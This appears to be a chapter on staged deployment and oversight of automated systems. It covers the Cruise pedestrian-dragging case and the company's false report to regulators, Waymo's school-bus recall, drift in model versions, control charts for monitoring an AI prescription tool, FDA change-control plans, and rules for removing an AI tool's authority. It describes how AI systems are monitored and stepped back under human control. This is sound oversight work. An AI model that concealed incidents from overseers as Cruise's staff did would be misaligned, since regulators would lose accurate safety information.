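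On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. An engineering firm hired by Cruise found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, but it should have stayed where it was. The software also failed to detect the person underneath the car.

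By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some who were about to brief regulators. Those staff planned to rely on a 45-second video to show the dragging, and they never mentioned it aloud. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. This account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation Cruise (2024) published. The firm could not establish which video the DMV had seen. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

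Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators, but its clients were Cruise and General Motors. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise's later settlement with prosecutors deserves more weight. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office describes two written reports to NHTSA that omitted the dragging. Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to influence the investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

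Cruise seems to have passed the August expansion gate too easily, given that the DMV wanted half its cars off the road a week later. But nothing shows that the wider permission caused the October collision, because the same software could have made the same mistake under the old one. The more serious weakness is that California's permits depended on what companies reported, and an operating record is only useful at a gate if it includes the worst events.

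The collision also doesn't show that Cruise's cars were unusually dangerous to pedestrians. Cruise called it the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. One injury over that distance is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000 miles. The DMV could act without knowing the rate because it had found that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

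### A Waymo update and the school buses

Waymo's driverless cars have a much better crash record than human drivers and had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. In mid-September the company released software that predicted other road users' behavior in a new way. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, the cars already had the feature that made them clear the way for buses, but it caused this problem only in combination with the new predictions. Testing either part alone could therefore have missed the fault.

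On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of a car passing a stopped school bus. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it noted that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week. At that rate, the faulty software may have driven roughly 18 million miles over nine weeks. One citation per 1.5 million miles would hardly show in an overall safety record, so the useful measure is the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car drove on.

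The repair did not end the violations. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded five in November after an earlier update, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). On 20 November the district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., as Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reported. Waymo refused, believing its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

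In December, Waymo tested its software with the Austin school district's buses. Ekbatani (2026) wrote in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that by mid-January the district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported one more on 25 March.

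A violation on 12 January had a different cause from the original fault. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, so the human fallback failed even though the software fix may have worked that morning. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, so Waymo's comparison with people has some basis.

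On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem, this time covering 2,895 vehicles. It said most of the incidents had happened after the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it.

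Waymo's gate for releasing new software failed here, letting through a version that handled school buses worse than the last. There was also no gate for continuing to drive near schools after the first repair fell short. The district proposed one but had no power to impose it. Working out how often Waymo's updates introduce faults would require a count of all its updates, including the harmless ones, which this case doesn't provide.

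### When old evidence stops applying

A new version is the clearest reason to doubt a tool's past record, because somebody decided to install it. Drift, such as the effect of new wind farms on the invented grid company's tool, is harder to spot because nobody has changed the tool. A new site can change many inputs at once, but this is easier to anticipate than drift.

The supplier of a general-purpose model may change it without telling the operators who build on it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Both versions are now obsolete, but a newer model can still be better on average and worse at the task a hospital uses it for.

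Tools and data connections can also change while the model's name stays the same, as Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI agents that help keep online services running. They recommend replaying representative failures after any update to the model, its tools or its stored knowledge. A hospital could keep 300 past cases that its tool handled correctly and rerun them every night. If an update made the tool fail 1% of such cases, the next run would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

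The hospital should also ask for a fixed version in its contract, with notice before the supplier retires it. The notice gives the hospital time for a new shadow run, but neither term will protect against drift in the patient population.

### A chart that triggers a review

Gradual changes need continuous monitoring, usually with a control chart. The chart shows how much a measure can vary by chance before someone should investigate.

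Suppose a hospital group uses an AI tool in 20 clinics. In each clinic the tool recommends 400 prescription renewals a week, and a pharmacist who checks all of them normally overturns 2%, or eight. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 2.8. A common choice is to investigate any result more than three standard deviations above the average. That limit is 16.4 here, so 17 overturned renewals in a week would trigger a review. If the group chose two standard deviations instead, 14 would trigger one.

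| Overturned renewals that trigger a review | False alarms a year, all 20 clinics | Staff time on false alarms, at 40 hours each | Average time to notice a doubling to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3.5 | 140 hours | 2.3 weeks |
| 14 | 34 | 1,360 hours | 1.4 weeks |

With the stricter limit, the group would spend about 1,220 extra hours a year on reviews and detect a doubling about a week sooner. In that week, the affected clinic would have about eight more bad recommendations than usual. The extra reviews aren't worth the time if a pharmacist is catching all of those recommendations, but they might be if the clinics check only a sample and the drugs are blood thinners. The table also omits the effect of frequent false alarms on staff, who will probably take the next one less seriously after investigating 30 of them.

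The chart is poor at detecting slow changes. If the share rose from 2% to 2.5%, the limit of 17 would take about nine months on average to trigger a review. A cumulative chart, which adds up small excesses from week to week, would usually detect such a change sooner.

A sudden improvement deserves attention too. If the true rate of overturned renewals is 2%, a clinic would have a week with none only about once in 3,200 weeks. Such a week therefore probably means the tool has changed or the pharmacist has stopped checking.

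### Changes approved in advance

If every update sent a product back to the start, makers would have a reason to leave known faults in place. The FDA addresses this problem for medical devices with the predetermined change control plan. Normally, a maker needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, the maker can instead describe future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without another application.

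In its guidance for AI devices, finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks makers to list the specific changes they intend to make. Makers should also explain how they will collect data, retrain and test the model, and inform users, and state which test results count as a pass. They should assess the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. A version that fails the planned tests should not go into use.

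For a sepsis model, a plan might allow yearly retraining on new patients, as long as the AUROC stays above 0.80 in each of four test hospitals. It might also let the model accept results from a new blood analyser after a comparison specified in the plan. The device has to stay within its intended use, so the plan could not cover turning it into a model that predicts kidney failure. A change from warning nurses to ordering antibiotics would also generally need a new application, because it changes the system's role in care.

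Such a plan applies a gate to updates, with the threshold set in advance. It works best for changes that engineers can foresee. Waymo's engineers could have listed "a better prediction method" in one, and the update would still have passed unless the planned tests included stopped school buses. The plan covers only the maker's changes, so a hospital has to watch for drift in its own patients and equipment. A maker that builds on another company's general-purpose model has to control which version it receives, or it cannot keep to its plan.

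The FDA's revised quality rules took effect in February 2026 and brought American requirements closer to the international standard ISO 13485. Makers now have to follow these rules when they document design changes, including changes made under a plan.

### Going back a stage

After each road failure, someone had to decide how much authority to take away. The table also includes two Waymo recalls from 2026 recorded by NHTSA, one for cars that might enter closed motorway construction zones and one for cars that might drive into standing water.

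| Case | Who acted | New limits | What would restore authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Uber the next day; Arizona's governor eight days after the crash | No testing on public roads for nine months | Uber's internal and external reviews, followed by changes to the system and its supervision |
| Cruise, August 2023 | California DMV, by request | At most 50 cars by day and 150 by night | Corrective action and the end of the investigation |
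| Cruise, October 2023 | California DMV, by order | Testing with a safety driver only | Steps set by the DMV, with no deadline |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | The school district asked and Waymo refused | None | Not applicable |
| Waymo and construction zones, 2026 | Waymo, as part of a recall | Restricted motorway driving | Software that detects and avoids the zones |
| Waymo and flooded roads, 2026 | Waymo, as part of a recall | Tighter weather limits | A permanent repair |

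In August, California asked Cruise to run fewer cars but kept it at the same stage, and the DMV reserved the option of suspending its permits (Mission Local, 2023). In October, the state ordered Cruise back to an earlier stage. Waymo instead narrowed its operational domain, which let most of its service continue. The Austin district had asked for the same sort of limit during school hours, so technical difficulty does not explain Waymo's refusal.

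No one in these cases announced in advance a number that would force a step back. Zhao, Qian and colleagues propose a rule for online services that comes closer. Under their rule, an agent returns to shadow running if it takes more actions that the records do not justify, or if the coverage of the monitoring data changes. It regains authority after a replay of past incidents and a "canary" trial, in which it acts on a small part of the live service where engineers can reverse its actions.

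The trigger is sensible because it can catch an agent that is guessing before it does harm. The survey does not specify how large the rise must be, so each operator would still need something like the control chart. The rule is also largely untested. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao, Qian and colleagues examined, 14 only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could act. Neither of those two had been tested in a controlled comparison in live use.

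A good rule makes it easier to remove an AI tool's authority than to restore it. In the invented grid company, any operator on shift should be able to return the switching tool to the advisory stage at once, without proving that it is at fault. Only the head of grid operations should be able to restore its authority, based on evidence about the specific failure. If operators had to ask the project's managers first, they would be in the same position as the Austin district, asking people who want the tool to keep running.

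How far back the tool moves should depend on what went wrong. If its proposals are good but it sometimes acts late, moving it back to the advisory stage is enough. If its proposals have got worse and nobody knows why, it should go back to shadow running, because operators may follow bad advice. If the fault occurs only in storms, the company may only need to remove storms from the tool's operational domain.

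Fixing the fault that caused an incident should also not be enough to restore a system's authority. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software and found that the car would have braked in time. This showed that the engineers had fixed the problem for that sequence of events, but it was little evidence of how the car would handle a different one. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two operators in each car, monitored their attention in real time, and kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It was still using that loop in late 2019.

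Cruise did not get as far. In 2024 it resumed testing with safety drivers in Arizona and planned to have people drive its cars manually in two California cities, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits.

An organization may also no longer have the people to run the earlier stage. Uber laid off the operator involved in the crash after closing its Tempe operation, and Cruise cut staff widely after its suspension, when it most needed people who knew what had gone wrong. In hospitals and control rooms, staff may remain but have lost some of their skill.

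Suppose a hospital's AI tool renews 40,000 prescriptions a month and doctors check 5% of them, at three minutes each. That takes 100 hours a month. Going back to checking every renewal would take 2,000 hours, or about 13 full-time doctors. The existing reviewers could check only 2,000 renewals, and the other 38,000 would have to wait or go through ordinary appointments. Some patients would run out of medicine, so an abrupt step back could do more harm than the fault that prompted it. The hospital could restore full checks for the riskiest drugs first, then for the rest as it finds more doctors.

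The hospital could also practise stepping back by having doctors check every renewal on one working day a month. This would take about 100 extra hours, so the hospital would have to find 13 doctors for that day. If it failed, it would know that it lacked the staff to follow its step-back rule.
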